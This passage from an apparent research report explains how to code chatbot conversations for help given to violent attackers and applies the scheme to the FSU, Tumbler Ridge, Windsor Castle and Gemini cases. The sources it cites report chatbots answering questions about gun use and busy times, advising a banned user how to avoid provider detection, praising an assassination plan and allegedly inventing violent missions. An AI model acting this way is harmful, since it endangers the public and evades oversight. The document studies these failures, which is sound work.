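Fiction is the hardest material to code. A novelist may ask for a frightening villain, and the chatbot's answer serves no handler function even if the villain is a competent killer. The coder should mark the episode only if something ties the story to real life, such as the name of the user's own school or a later remark that the plan is real. A user's view of what is fictional can change partway through a conversation. One user in Moore and colleagues' sample began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

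Questions about news and history are easier to code. People ask about yesterday's attack because they are afraid or curious, and students ask about terrorist campaigns because they have essays to write. Such a question becomes relevant when the user applies the answer to their own plan. Admiration for a past attacker is a middle case. The question alone is not marked, but the chatbot's reply counts as escalation if it joins in the admiration and the user has talked of doing the same.

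Many innocent conversations about weapons concern hunting or sport shooting. In these, the coder should look for a human target and ignore how much information the chatbot gives about rifles. If the user later names such a target, the coder should leave the codes for earlier episodes unchanged, perhaps adding a note under "purpose unstated".

A suicidal user with no other target needs urgent help, but a reply that encourages suicide needs a separate code because it is a different failure from encouraging an attack. Episodes that combine suicide and an attack are still coded for the handler's functions. Kassim wanted the police to kill Hervouët during her attack, for example, and a user may talk of dying and taking others along. Even careful readers confuse self-harm with violence towards others. In Moore and colleagues' validation exercise, software and one of three human raters classified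 a message containing "Put the knife down if you can" as discouraging violence towards others, although the user seems to have been threatening self-harm.

The coding sheet should have an "other" column for what handlers did outside the four functions, such as giving religious permission. It would also be sensible to try the sheet on a handler's messages before using it on a chatbot's, because the rules are wrong if they make Hussain's messages to Abdulkader look innocuous.

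### Describing the reply

The coder records who raised the subject as "user", "chatbot" or "unclear", using "unclear" when the first mention may be in a missing part of the log.

Three levels are enough to code how specific a reply is. A reply at the lowest level has no usable content, a general reply would suit almost anyone, and a specific reply fits the user's target, timetable or equipment. A published account should give the level and kind of help, such as "specific logistical advice", but leave out the advice itself.

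The last entry describes what the chatbot did with the request:

- It refused if it withheld the help or argued against violence.
- It informed if it supplied facts without favouring an attack.
- It encouraged if it approved of the violence or urged the user on.
- It directed if it proposed a particular act or told the user to carry one out.

These labels can't be exclusive, because a reply may open with a refusal and then answer the question. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, met a similar problem in 448 short conversations in which a user verbally abused an assistant during a harmless task. They concluded that one label for refusal was inadequate, since an assistant can set a boundary and still do the work. When coding a chatbot as a possible handler, the coder should record both the refusal and the answer. Someone who copied down only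 the first sentence of each such reply would code it as "refused" instead of "refused and informed", which is a quite different result.

### A study of real conversations

The study by Moore and colleagues is the closest published model for much of this work. It covers delusions rather than attacks, but the researchers coded real chat logs, and some of their codes concern violence. The logs came from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of them from a support group. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers did not choose these people to represent chatbot users in general, so the study's percentages can't be used to estimate how chatbots usually behave.

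The team wrote 28 codes in five groups, covering sycophancy, delusions, relationships, mental health and harm. A language model then applied the codes, reading each message with the three before it for context and scoring how strongly it fitted. Four codes matter here:

- A user expresses violent thoughts if they explicitly threaten, plan or wish for present or future physical harm to other people. Fiction, games, metaphor, past intentions and self-harm don't count.
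- A chatbot facilitates violence if it offers methods, instructions or guidance, or suggests that the user be violent.
- A chatbot discourages violence if it explicitly argues against it, tries to calm the situation or refuses to help.
- A chatbot validates violent feelings if it treats the user's anger as understandable without endorsing harm.

The code for facilitating violence covers encouragement as well as practical help. The researchers' example of a match is a reply telling a user to want blood and burn everything down, which contains no practical guidance. In the handler scheme, that reply would count as escalation, while weapons advice would count as logistics, so Moore and colleagues' total can't be divided between the two.

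To check the codes, the researchers took ten messages that the model had flagged for each code and ten random ones, 560 in all, and had three people judge each message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the majority of the human judges 77.9 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged 116 messages and missed eight. Two of the researchers also read all 133 messages that the model had flagged as violent thoughts by users and confirmed 82.

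Those 82 messages are about one in 4,800 of the collection, and only two of the 19 users wrote five or more of them. Jared Moore, the lead author, told Futurism that such conversations were "edge cases" within the group, though he also called the chatbots' failures "obviously concerning".

The researchers then examined the three messages that followed each violent one. The chatbot validated the user's feelings in 59.6 percent of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7 percent. In 33.3 percent it encouraged or facilitated violence, which would be roughly 27 of the 82. In one example, a user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. Someone coding for the handler's functions would mark this as escalation, raised by the user, with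 encouragement and no practical help, because the chatbot endorsed revenge even though it suggested waiting.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Researchers confirmed all 82 of the users' messages by hand but relied on a model to label the chatbot's replies. When human judges checked ten messages the model had flagged as facilitating violence, a majority agreed with the label on only three. The result was the same for ten messages flagged as discouraging violence. Ten messages is a small sample, and false alarms may be rarer right after a user has talked about killing someone. Still, the true share of encouraging replies could be well below a third. The three-message windows can also overlap, so the same reply can be counted after two different user messages.

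Across all the logs, the model flagged 690 chatbot messages as discouraging violence, 179 as facilitating it and 912 as validating violent feelings. Discouragement is almost four times as common as facilitation in these totals, which doesn't match the percentages because the totals include replies to users who had expressed no violent thought. Most of the 179 must fall outside the short windows after the 82 messages. Some will be false alarms, and in others the chatbot may have raised violence itself. A coder looking for a handler needs to know which, so the coding sheet needs an entry for who raised the subject.

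### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the same episodes separately and compare answers only when both have finished. Suppose they look for reassurance in 100 episodes. Both mark it in 20 episodes, and neither marks it in 65. Only the first coder marks it in 8, and only the second marks it in 7. They agree on 85 of the 100 episodes, so their observed agreement is 0.85.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since most episodes contain no reassurance and two careless coders would often both leave the box empty. The first coder marked 28 episodes and the second marked 27. If they had placed those marks at random, the probability that both marked a given episode would be 0.28 × 0.27, or about 0.08, and the probability that both left it blank would be 0.72 × 0.73, or about 0.53. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.60.

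Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.62 using the unrounded chance figure. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Whether the reassurance code's kappa of 0.62 is good enough is a matter of convention. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which coded descriptions of chatbot characters, calls its kappa of 0.82 "almost perfect". *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), an audit of replies to suicidal users, analysed only features with a kappa above 0.60 and dropped the type of person or service that a chatbot recommended, which had 0.54. The reassurance code just passes that standard. But the coders agreed on only 20 of the 35 episodes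 that at least one of them marked, so anyone who reports a total should say how they settled the other 15.

Kappa can fall sharply when a function is rare. Suppose the two coders still disagree on 15 episodes, but both mark only 2 and neither marks 83. Observed agreement is still 0.85, but kappa drops to about 0.13. Handler functions will be rare in most logs, so high percentage agreement alone is nearly useless as a test. On the randomly chosen half of Moore and colleagues' test messages, the model and the human majority agreed 87 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.45.

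Coders can add more of the suspicious episodes to the test, as the suicide audit did with uncommon behaviours. Kappa then measures agreement on a sample chosen to include hard cases, and the sample no longer shows how common the behaviour is. Each function also needs its own kappa, because an average could hide complete confusion about reassurance when coders easily agree about weapons.

### Counting who proposed each step first

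The initiative share is the fraction of steps towards an attack that were first proposed by the chatbot. A step is anything new that brings an attack closer, such as a violent aim, a target, a date, a means or an act of commitment. Each step counts once, for whoever mentioned it first, even if the other side later developed it. This report introduces the measure, which has not yet been used on real cases.

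An invented user talks to a chatbot on three evenings. On the first, he describes how his former manager humiliated him and writes that he wants to hurt someone for it. The chatbot replies that anyone would be angry. On the second evening, he names the manager as his target, and the chatbot suggests a date for the attack. On the third, he asks for help getting a weapon, and the chatbot refuses. He then admits that he is losing his nerve. The chatbot tells him he has come too far to stop and suggests he write a farewell letter.

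Of the five steps, the user proposed the violent aim, the target and the weapon, and the chatbot proposed the date and the letter. The chatbot's initiative share is therefore 2/5, or 0.40. The weapon still counts as a step despite the refusal, because the user proposed it.

The reply about having come too far is reassurance, so it doesn't count as a step, though it may be the most dangerous thing the chatbot wrote. The measure's main weakness is that a chatbot could talk someone out of every doubt and still have an initiative share of zero. The share therefore has to appear beside the marks for the four functions and can't replace them.

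With so few steps, small coding choices also change the fraction a lot. A coder who counted the manager and his workplace as two separate targets would get 2/6. Printing the fraction and listing the steps is better than reporting "33 percent" as if it came from a large sample.

The same count works for human handlers. Al-Sudani told Lutchman to attack in the United States, picked the date and asked for a recorded pledge, while Lutchman chose the restaurant. On those four steps alone, al-Sudani's share would be 3/4. This rough figure comes from a summary of the case, and a count from the messages might differ.

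### Errors in reading a transcript

Knowing that a user went on to attack can make an ordinary question look sinister, such as when a building closes, though thousands of other people may have asked the same thing. Coders should therefore work through the log in order, recording each episode before they read the next, and preferably without knowing the outcome. They should also code logs from users who never attacked anyone, mixed in with the rest. If those logs receive nearly as many marks, the marks do little to distinguish attackers from other users. These comparison logs matter even more in a notorious case, because the coders will probably recognise the attacker even if the names are disguised.

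Litigants choose excerpts to win, so the coder does not calculate a share from exhibits, however long they are. In the invented case, a plaintiff might quote only the date, the request for a weapon and the farewell letter, which would make the chatbot's share 2/3. The provider might respond by quoting only the violent aim, the target and the refused request, which would make the share zero, even though both sides quoted accurately.

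Missing sessions can unintentionally cause similar problems. A user can delete conversations, switch to another company's chatbot or open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after OpenAI banned the first. The earliest surviving mention of a target may then be the tenth. If a coder can't tell who first proposed a step, the coder should calculate the share both ways. In the invented case, not knowing who first proposed the date would give a range of 1/5 to 2/5.

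Even a complete log shows only the order of messages, not what caused the user's choices. When the chatbot proposes a date and the user accepts it, the user may already have had that date in mind for a month. A user who is the first to mention violence may still have been influenced by weeks of chatbot replies that fed his grievance.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analyzed logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades. A version in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. A user's delusional message had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the reverse, but that effect faded faster, and after about two turns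 the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the most persistent effect on what it wrote next.

If the same holds for violence, a chatbot that has once approved of an attack may keep approving, and the first of five encouraging episodes might do much to cause the other four. But the study concerned delusions, and its method tests for Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. Mehta and colleagues say that this does not prove cause. Something outside the log, such as a week without sleep or a quarrel at home, could drive both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. An experiment could separate these explanations, but it would require deliberately leading people into delusion, which the researchers rightly considered unethical.

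## Reading the records of attackers who asked for information

In six attacks between January 2025 and February 2026, the attacker seems to have used a chatbot mainly to ask questions. For most of these attacks, the public has seen little beyond the questions. The mass shooting at Florida State University has by far the fullest record, so it is the best case to try the coding on.

### Florida State University

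On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at the student union of Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. The accused, an FSU student, has pleaded not guilty to two counts of murder and seven of attempted murder (AP, *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed*, 2025). The court moved his trial from November 2025 to October 2026 and then to June 2027 (Chaney, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, 2026), so no jury has yet heard the chat evidence.

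OpenAI says that soon after the shooting it found an account it believed to be the suspect's and told the police, according to the US magazine Mother Jones. The state attorney's office later released the chats to reporters who asked for them. The chats contain more than 13,000 messages spanning more than a year, News4JAX reports in *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect's ChatGPT messages* (2026).

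Each passage that reporters quote from this log is as good evidence as a court exhibit. The passages include ChatGPT's replies, and nobody seems to dispute that they are genuine. But reporters have quoted only a tiny fraction of the messages, and they chose them knowing about the shooting.

Much of the log is ordinary. WKMG found conversations about history, Christianity, exercise and video games, and the accused once asked ChatGPT to compare him with the hero of a game. He also wrote about being lonely and failing at dating, and asked why he couldn't relate to people his own age. ChatGPT sometimes told him that it couldn't diagnose him, described the symptoms of depression and suggested a counsellor, or a crisis line if he needed immediate help. When he asked how FSU handles suicides and how the police investigate them, the replies alternated between expressing concern for him and giving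 the sort of information a web search might produce.

In 2024 he asked whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified. He asked about Timothy McVeigh, the bomber, at least twice more. In March 2025 he asked how terrorism relates to mass shootings, and whether the gunmen at Columbine High School and Virginia Tech counted as terrorists. A student writing an essay could have asked all of these questions.

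WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* reports that he expressed suicidal thoughts on the morning of the shooting. He was upset about a girl and asked what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug". ChatGPT tried to console him. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, why a recent school shooting hadn't been on television, and how many victims it takes to get national coverage. After ChatGPT answered, he named a number and asked whether it would be enough at FSU. ChatGPT said it almost certainly would.

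That day he also asked when the student union was busiest, whether most school shooters are convicted, and how two kinds of gun work. Orlando Weekly reports that ChatGPT dealt with the gun questions over about two hours without asking why he wanted to know.

Reporters disagree about his last question. WKMG and the Tallahassee station WTXL both end their accounts with his question about busy times. Another local station, WCTV, which first reported the chats, compared the log with the police timeline and found that he asked how to operate a shotgun about three minutes before the shooting began, and that ChatGPT told him. A newspaper report listed in the AI Incident Database under *Incident 1487* (2026) gives the interval as four minutes. WCTV's version is probably right because it is based on the message times, whereas the other two stations may have arranged the questions by subject.

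### Coding the Florida State chats

The hardest decision is whether the accused had revealed a violent purpose. In the passages reporters have quoted, he never told ChatGPT that he meant to attack anyone, so a strict coder would put every episode under "purpose unstated" and leave the four functions blank. OpenAI similarly argues in one of the lawsuits over the shooting that it could not have known what he planned, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

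A better place to draw the line is his question about a particular number of victims at FSU. He had just learned what attracts national coverage, and he applied that to a real place he had asked about before. He had also expressed suicidal thoughts that morning. His question is hard to read as one about the news, though it falls short of a confession and a frightened student might conceivably ask it.

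On this reading, the reply about when the student union was busiest counts as target selection, because it could help him choose a time. The replies about guns count as logistics. In all of these replies, ChatGPT gave him specific information without urging him on. Another careful coder could keep to the strict reading, so a published coding should give both results.

This distinction also leaves some unpleasant material under "purpose unstated". When he first asked how many victims it takes to attract attention, ChatGPT gave a number and, according to Orlando Weekly, also described the kinds of place and victim that attract it. The reply compared possible targets, so it would count as target selection if he had already revealed a plan. He hadn't, so it stays there, even though his next question makes it look much worse.

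ChatGPT's assurance that a shooting at FSU would make the national news belongs in the "other" column, as publicity. Islamic State's handlers wanted publicity for the group, but here the user was the one interested in attention, and the chatbot told him he would get it. "Informed" describes the reply better than escalation does, because the reply expressed no approval of his aim, though telling someone that his plan would achieve its aim might be escalation.

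Nothing that reporters have quoted clearly shows ChatGPT reassuring the accused about an attack, though it did comfort him about his life. His questions about convictions and prisons are harder to classify, because they may have expressed a fear of what would happen to him after an attack. If ChatGPT made the punishment sound bearable, a coder might count that as reassurance. WBBJ describes the replies that day as factual, but only their full text could show whether they reassured him.

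A flattering phrase can also mislead the coder. When the FSU shooting suspect asked why a recent school shooting wasn't on television, ChatGPT began its answer with "Great question", according to The Answer Tampa's *Uthmeier investigating ChatGPT for role in FSU shootings*. This isn't escalation, because chatbots praise questions about almost anything, and the praise was for his question rather than for violence.

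Facts can encourage people too, even when the tone is neutral. A specialist in threat assessment, in which trained practitioners use a structured method to judge whether someone is moving towards violence, told Mother Jones about roughly half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots. The specialist said that the people in these cases were insecure and that getting technical information gave them "a feeling of power". This is one anonymous practitioner's impression, and it doesn't concern FSU in particular. If it is right, saying that a chatbot only "informed" an attacker may understate its effect.

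The user raised the subject in every exchange that reporters have quoted. ChatGPT ended its last answer about the shotgun by offering to adapt the advice if he had a different model, and it ended another answer about guns by inviting him to say more. These offers make the next question easier to ask, but they don't propose a new step towards an attack. The place, time and weapons all seem to have come from him. A coder still can't report an initiative share of zero, because the excerpts leave out nearly all of the log.

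One victim's family describes ChatGPT very differently in a complaint that Riedman summarises in *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack*. The family says that ChatGPT flattered the accused, encouraged his delusions and helped convince him that bringing about change can require violence, which would be escalation. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers he could have found elsewhere and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

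The excerpts from the final morning fit OpenAI's description of the tone better than the family's. But a factual answer can still help with target selection or logistics, so OpenAI's denial doesn't rule out those two marks. The family's strongest claims also concern months of earlier conversation about ideology, and the public has seen little of it. The replies about McVeigh are the ones to read first, since they would show whether ChatGPT ever joined in any admiration for him.

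### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

People around her had seen signs of trouble for years. Mother Jones reports that she had suicidal thoughts, had once been held in a hospital against her will, used drugs, and spent a lot of time with violent and extremist material online. She had left school several years earlier. In 2023 police came to the house after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At some point police took guns from the home and later returned them, though the authorities say she used other guns in the attack. The chats therefore cover only part of what was happening in her life, and many other warnings came before them.

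In September 2026, Mother Jones published the first report on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reports that, according to the magazine, she had used her first account to seek advice on mass-killing scenarios set in a real, well-known shopping mall. OpenAI banned that account in June 2025 without telling the police. She then opened a second account and told ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot reportedly explained why her messages had drawn attention and advised her on how to avoid this in future.

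The magazine also says that ChatGPT gave her tactical advice about mass killing. Its reporter, Mark Follman, told Vennavally-Rao for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) that the accounts contained long violent fantasies, conversations about firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious. She had uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she often got an answer eventually. On the day of the attack, her last exchanges were about what time of day school shootings happen.

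A second article followed in November. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) summarises it as saying that ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories in the months before the shooting. The Canadian Press adds that the chatbot called one accessory, which bore her nickname, "super cute" and later suggested improvements. According to a sentence quoted in Armed with Reason's *GVPanorama* (2026), she was also discussing homemade explosives and ways of killing herself during this period.

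### How far to trust the Tumbler Ridge reports

The November article cites several unnamed people, so it ranks near the bottom as evidence, along with the September one. The magazine's parent company is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which the magazine discloses. But Follman says he has read "significant portions" of the chats, which is much better than hearing about them from someone else.

The best evidence that the magazine's quotations are real comes from the judge who ordered the release of the chats on 3 December. OpenAI had asked the court to keep all of them secret, but the judge refused, partly because media coverage had already made many of the messages public. The judge would be unlikely to write that if the magazine had invented them. However, the ruling doesn't establish that every quotation is accurate or that the magazine chose them fairly.

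The weapons passages that the judge withheld were described as involving "tactical advice and operational guidance". That description may come from the plaintiffs, who had asked for the redactions, but it is still good evidence that some replies about weapons went beyond generalities. The court is due to release the rest on 8 December, which will make some of the magazine's claims much easier to check.

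OpenAI has added little. It did not respond to The Canadian Press's repeated requests for comment on the September article, and Follman says it has declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. OpenAI has said only that it discovered that account after police named the attacker, according to The Canadian Press's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban*. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case, The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

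The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed soon after the attack that OpenAI had contacted them and that they were reviewing the attacker's devices and online activity, as MCAC reports in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). When reporters asked in September whether officers had seen the chats, a spokesman said that every company that received a request for information had complied. His answer suggests that officers have seen the chats but does not confirm it. The investigation is ongoing.

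### Coding the Tumbler Ridge reports

If the reports are accurate, logistics is the clearest function. The November article describes specific help with a weapons accessory that the attacker had already made, so the attacker seems to have raised the subject. The advice on avoiding the provider's attention is also logistics, similar to al-Sudani's advice to Lutchman on avoiding capture.

It is unclear whether the attacker or ChatGPT first proposed hiding from the provider. She told ChatGPT that she had lost her first account, but the published summaries don't show whether she then asked how to keep the second. If ChatGPT volunteered the advice, this would be the only step in any of the six cases that a chatbot appears to have proposed first. The released chats should show whether she asked.

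Target selection is likely but unproven. She asked about scenarios in a real mall, and on the last day she asked about the times of school shootings. Coders would need to see ChatGPT's replies to both questions and know whether she had revealed a purpose by then.

A real mall could tie her violent fantasies to real life. A working weapons accessory could too, at least in conversations after she mentioned it. She may have written other fantasies for their own sake. The judge noted that one central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had said she was a minor with mental health problems, including when she requested violent sexual fantasies. Those replies may have been a serious failure without serving any of the handler's four functions.

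The compliment on her accessory is a borderline case, because ChatGPT might have said the same to a hobbyist. If she had already linked the accessory to a plan to kill, the coder should mark escalation and enter "encouraged" beside "informed". Otherwise, the remark is just ChatGPT's usual flattery. No published account describes ChatGPT responding to a doubt or fear about attacking, so reassurance stays blank for now.

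### Four thinner records

Investigators in the other cases have mostly described what the attacker asked. A question can show what the attacker wanted, but it can't receive a function mark because the chatbot may have refused to answer.

In January 2025, a suicidal army veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Mother Jones reports that he had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on evading surveillance. Of the thin records, only this one has some direct evidence about the replies, because OpenAI described them. It said that ChatGPT had responded with information that was already public and "provided warnings against harmful or illegal activities". OpenAI had more interest in mentioning the warnings than in admitting that the chatbot had answered. By OpenAI's account, the reply was logistics if the man had revealed a violent purpose, and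 the coder should enter both "refused" and "informed". Without the wording of the replies, outsiders cannot tell how specific the information was.

In May 2025, a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to Mother Jones, Finnish authorities said he had made hundreds of chatbot queries, including some about stabbing, hiding evidence and mass killings. Accounts differ on whether he used ChatGPT to prepare for about four months or about six. CNN's figure of nearly four months is better supported because it comes from court documents. The chatbot's likely function was logistics, since he asked about both preparation and avoiding discovery. However, the length of time he spent asking questions doesn't establish how much help he received, because the replies could have been anything from refusals to detailed advice and may have changed during that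 time.

The same month, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. Federal investigators said that he had used an AI chat application to look up explosives. They said this in a case against another man, whom they accused of supplying the bomber with chemicals. The bomber may therefore have had logistical help from both a chatbot and a person, though only the person could send him physical materials. The investigators' claim covers only what he searched for, so it is unclear whether the chatbot helped him.

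An attacker in Stewartville, Minnesota, asked the most unusual questions. In December 2025, the 19-year-old former student shot a member of the high school wrestling team he had helped coach, then killed himself. The boy was hospitalized in critical condition. Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, draws on about 100 pages of documents that a local newspaper, the Post Bulletin, obtained. They include an account of what investigators found on the attacker's phone. This is a solid source for what the attacker asked, although Riedman often criticizes AI companies.

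A week before the shooting, the attacker asked ChatGPT whether a man who kills, repents and then kills himself goes to heaven or hell. Munther Saleh had asked Hussain a similar question, and Hussain gave permission. ChatGPT's answer is unknown. If it told the attacker that repentance would save such a man, a coder might record the reply as reassurance, because the question sounds like a fear about going ahead. A reply that urged him not to hurt anyone would count as a refusal. The published evidence doesn't establish the claim in Riedman's headline that ChatGPT "advised" him.

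He looked for practical information outside ChatGPT. His browser history contained searches about ammunition and the type of rifle he used, so it would be wrong to attribute every troubling search in this case to the chatbot. The rifle came from his parents' basement. His parents and the boy he shot also knew that he had talked of harming himself, so he had not disclosed this only to ChatGPT.

At least four of the six attackers, counting the accused at FSU, had suicidal thoughts or killed themselves. A coder who counted episodes about suicide and episodes about weapons separately could miss that one followed the other within hours. At FSU, the order of events on the final morning reveals more than any total. In the cases with sparser records, nobody can yet reconstruct the order.

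In the table, "likely" means that the questions point to a function but the public can't see enough of the replies to confirm it.

| Attack | Grade of evidence | Functions | Who raised them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Released court records, as reporters quote them | Target selection and logistics, unless the coder reads his purpose as unstated; publicity under "other" | User | Most of the log, especially replies about terrorism and punishment |
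| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Press reports with undisclosed or unnamed sources; a court ruling gives partial support | Logistics; target selection likely; escalation possible | User, but unclear for advice on avoiding the provider's attention | The chats themselves, some of which will stay sealed |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Press report and the provider's statement | Logistics likely, with warnings | User | The wording of the replies and any stated purpose |
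| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Press report citing court documents | Logistics likely | User | The replies |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Federal investigators' allegation | Logistics likely | User | The replies |
| Stewartville, December 2025 | Summary of investigators' documents | None established; reassurance possible | User | The reply to the question about heaven and hell |

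## Reading the records in which a chatbot encouraged the user or set tasks

The record of the Windsor Castle case clearly shows a chatbot answering a doubt about going ahead, which nothing published from those six attacks does. Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the castle's private grounds on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. For three weeks he had been talking to Sarai, a character he had created on Replika, an app that lets users design and talk to an artificial companion.

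### What Chail had already decided

In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, the judge had to establish how ill Chail was and when he formed his plan (Hilliard, 2023). Chail told a psychiatrist that he conceived it in early 2021, to give his life a purpose and avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians. Between February and April he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", after the estate where the Queen usually spent the holiday. He tried to obtain a firearm, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow, before he joined Replika on 2 December.

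Sarai therefore can't have been the first to propose the aim, the victim or the weapon. Coders can seldom be this sure from a log alone, but here job applications and a purchase establish the dates. Chail's journal is less reliable. He claimed in it to have been planning since his schooldays, and he may have rewritten entries to suit the story he wanted to tell.

Chail and Sarai exchanged about 5,000 messages, by the usual count. Hilliard gives no total and mentions exchanges from only ten days, often in paraphrase. As evidence, these exchanges are about as good as court exhibits, but he chose them to settle a question about Chail's mind, which is slightly different from the question of what Sarai contributed.

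### How Sarai answered

On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, and asked whether it still loved him and thought he was a good person. Because he declared a violent purpose so early, a coder doesn't face the difficulty of the Florida State chats. On 17 December he named the Queen as his target. Sarai called this wise, which counts as escalation on a subject the user had raised.

The clearest reassurance came on 22 December, when Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned and Sarai told him this would be all right. The reply also touches on target selection because it concerned timing, but it contained no information. Chail booked his train to Windsor the same day. Hilliard's remarks don't establish whether he booked it before or after asking, and a coder with the full log would want to check.

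Another exchange is harder to code. On 13 December Chail asked whether Sarai thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai said it did not think so. On its face, his question expressed doubt about himself, not about the attack. But he had already said he was an assassin, so asking whether he was delusional was close to asking whether he should stop. Careful coders could disagree about which reading to use, and they should record any disagreement.

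Sarai also objected to one part of the plan, Chail's death. On 11 December, when he said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. When he said on Christmas Eve that he would die the next day, Sarai told him that it would never let that happen, but then agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive, so the promise undercut Sarai's objection and weakened a fear that might have held him back. Miski, the Islamic State supporter in Somalia, had similarly offered Elton Simpson paradise, but the reward Sarai offered was union with itself.

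One line in Chail's journal could change how his case is coded. He wrote that his "love", meaning Sarai, had told him his target would be at a castle. If the chatbot wrote this, it supplied a location, which is target selection. But Chail also heard a female voice, which he believed was the same person as the app, so only the log could show which of them mentioned the castle.

### What weight the court gave Sarai

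The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. But two who took opposite sides both thought the chatbot, Sarai, might have influenced him, though neither said that he would have stayed at home without it. One, who treated him in hospital, said that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to have given. The other, whom the prosecution instructed, thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have "served to bolster and reinforce" his intentions.

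Hilliard didn't need to decide how much difference Sarai made, and he left the question open. In his view, one sign that Chail was psychotic by Christmas was his belief that he could reach a real being through the app and join it after death. But Hilliard also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and that his responsibility was still significant. He reduced the sentence for mental disorder and made no separate allowance for the chatbot's encouragement. Chail received nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

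The same record contains evidence that Sarai helped to stop the attack. Chail told the police that, once he was in position, he remembered what "the woman" had said earlier in the month about his purpose being to live, and decided to come out of hiding. He gave this account two months later and had an obvious reason to describe a change of heart, but Hilliard accepted it. Anyone who treats Sarai's approving replies as a contribution to the attack has to weigh this reply against them.

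In December 2025, Allen called Chail's case the only confirmed example of a chatbot aiding someone's "self-radicalisation" towards political violence. That seems too strong because, by the judge's dates, Chail had held his intention for most of a year, and Sarai may have helped to sustain it for three weeks.

### The Gemini lawsuit

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. His marriage was breaking down. Chow (2026) reports in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* that police had arrested him that January on a charge of domestic violence against his wife, and that he pleaded not guilty. His father knew of no mental-health problems. Gavalas killed himself on 2 October. His father then found chat logs that ran to 2,000 printed pages, and sued Google in March 2026.

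In the complaint, Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini persuaded his son that it was conscious, in love with him and held captive, and that it invented missions to free it. On 29 September, Gavalas allegedly drove to a site near Miami airport with knives and tactical gear. Gemini had allegedly told him that a truck carrying a humanoid robot would arrive there, and that he should stage an accident that left no witnesses. No truck came. Two days later, Gemini allegedly sent him to fetch a medical mannequin with a door code that didn't work. Other alleged messages urged him to buy guns illegally and told him that his father was a foreign agent.

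The Miami Herald quotes a passage in which the father's lawyers call the first mission a "mass casualty attack". The order they quote from the log is narrower: "Ensure the complete destruction of the transport vehicle and… witnesses". The number of people this covered would have depended on who was there.

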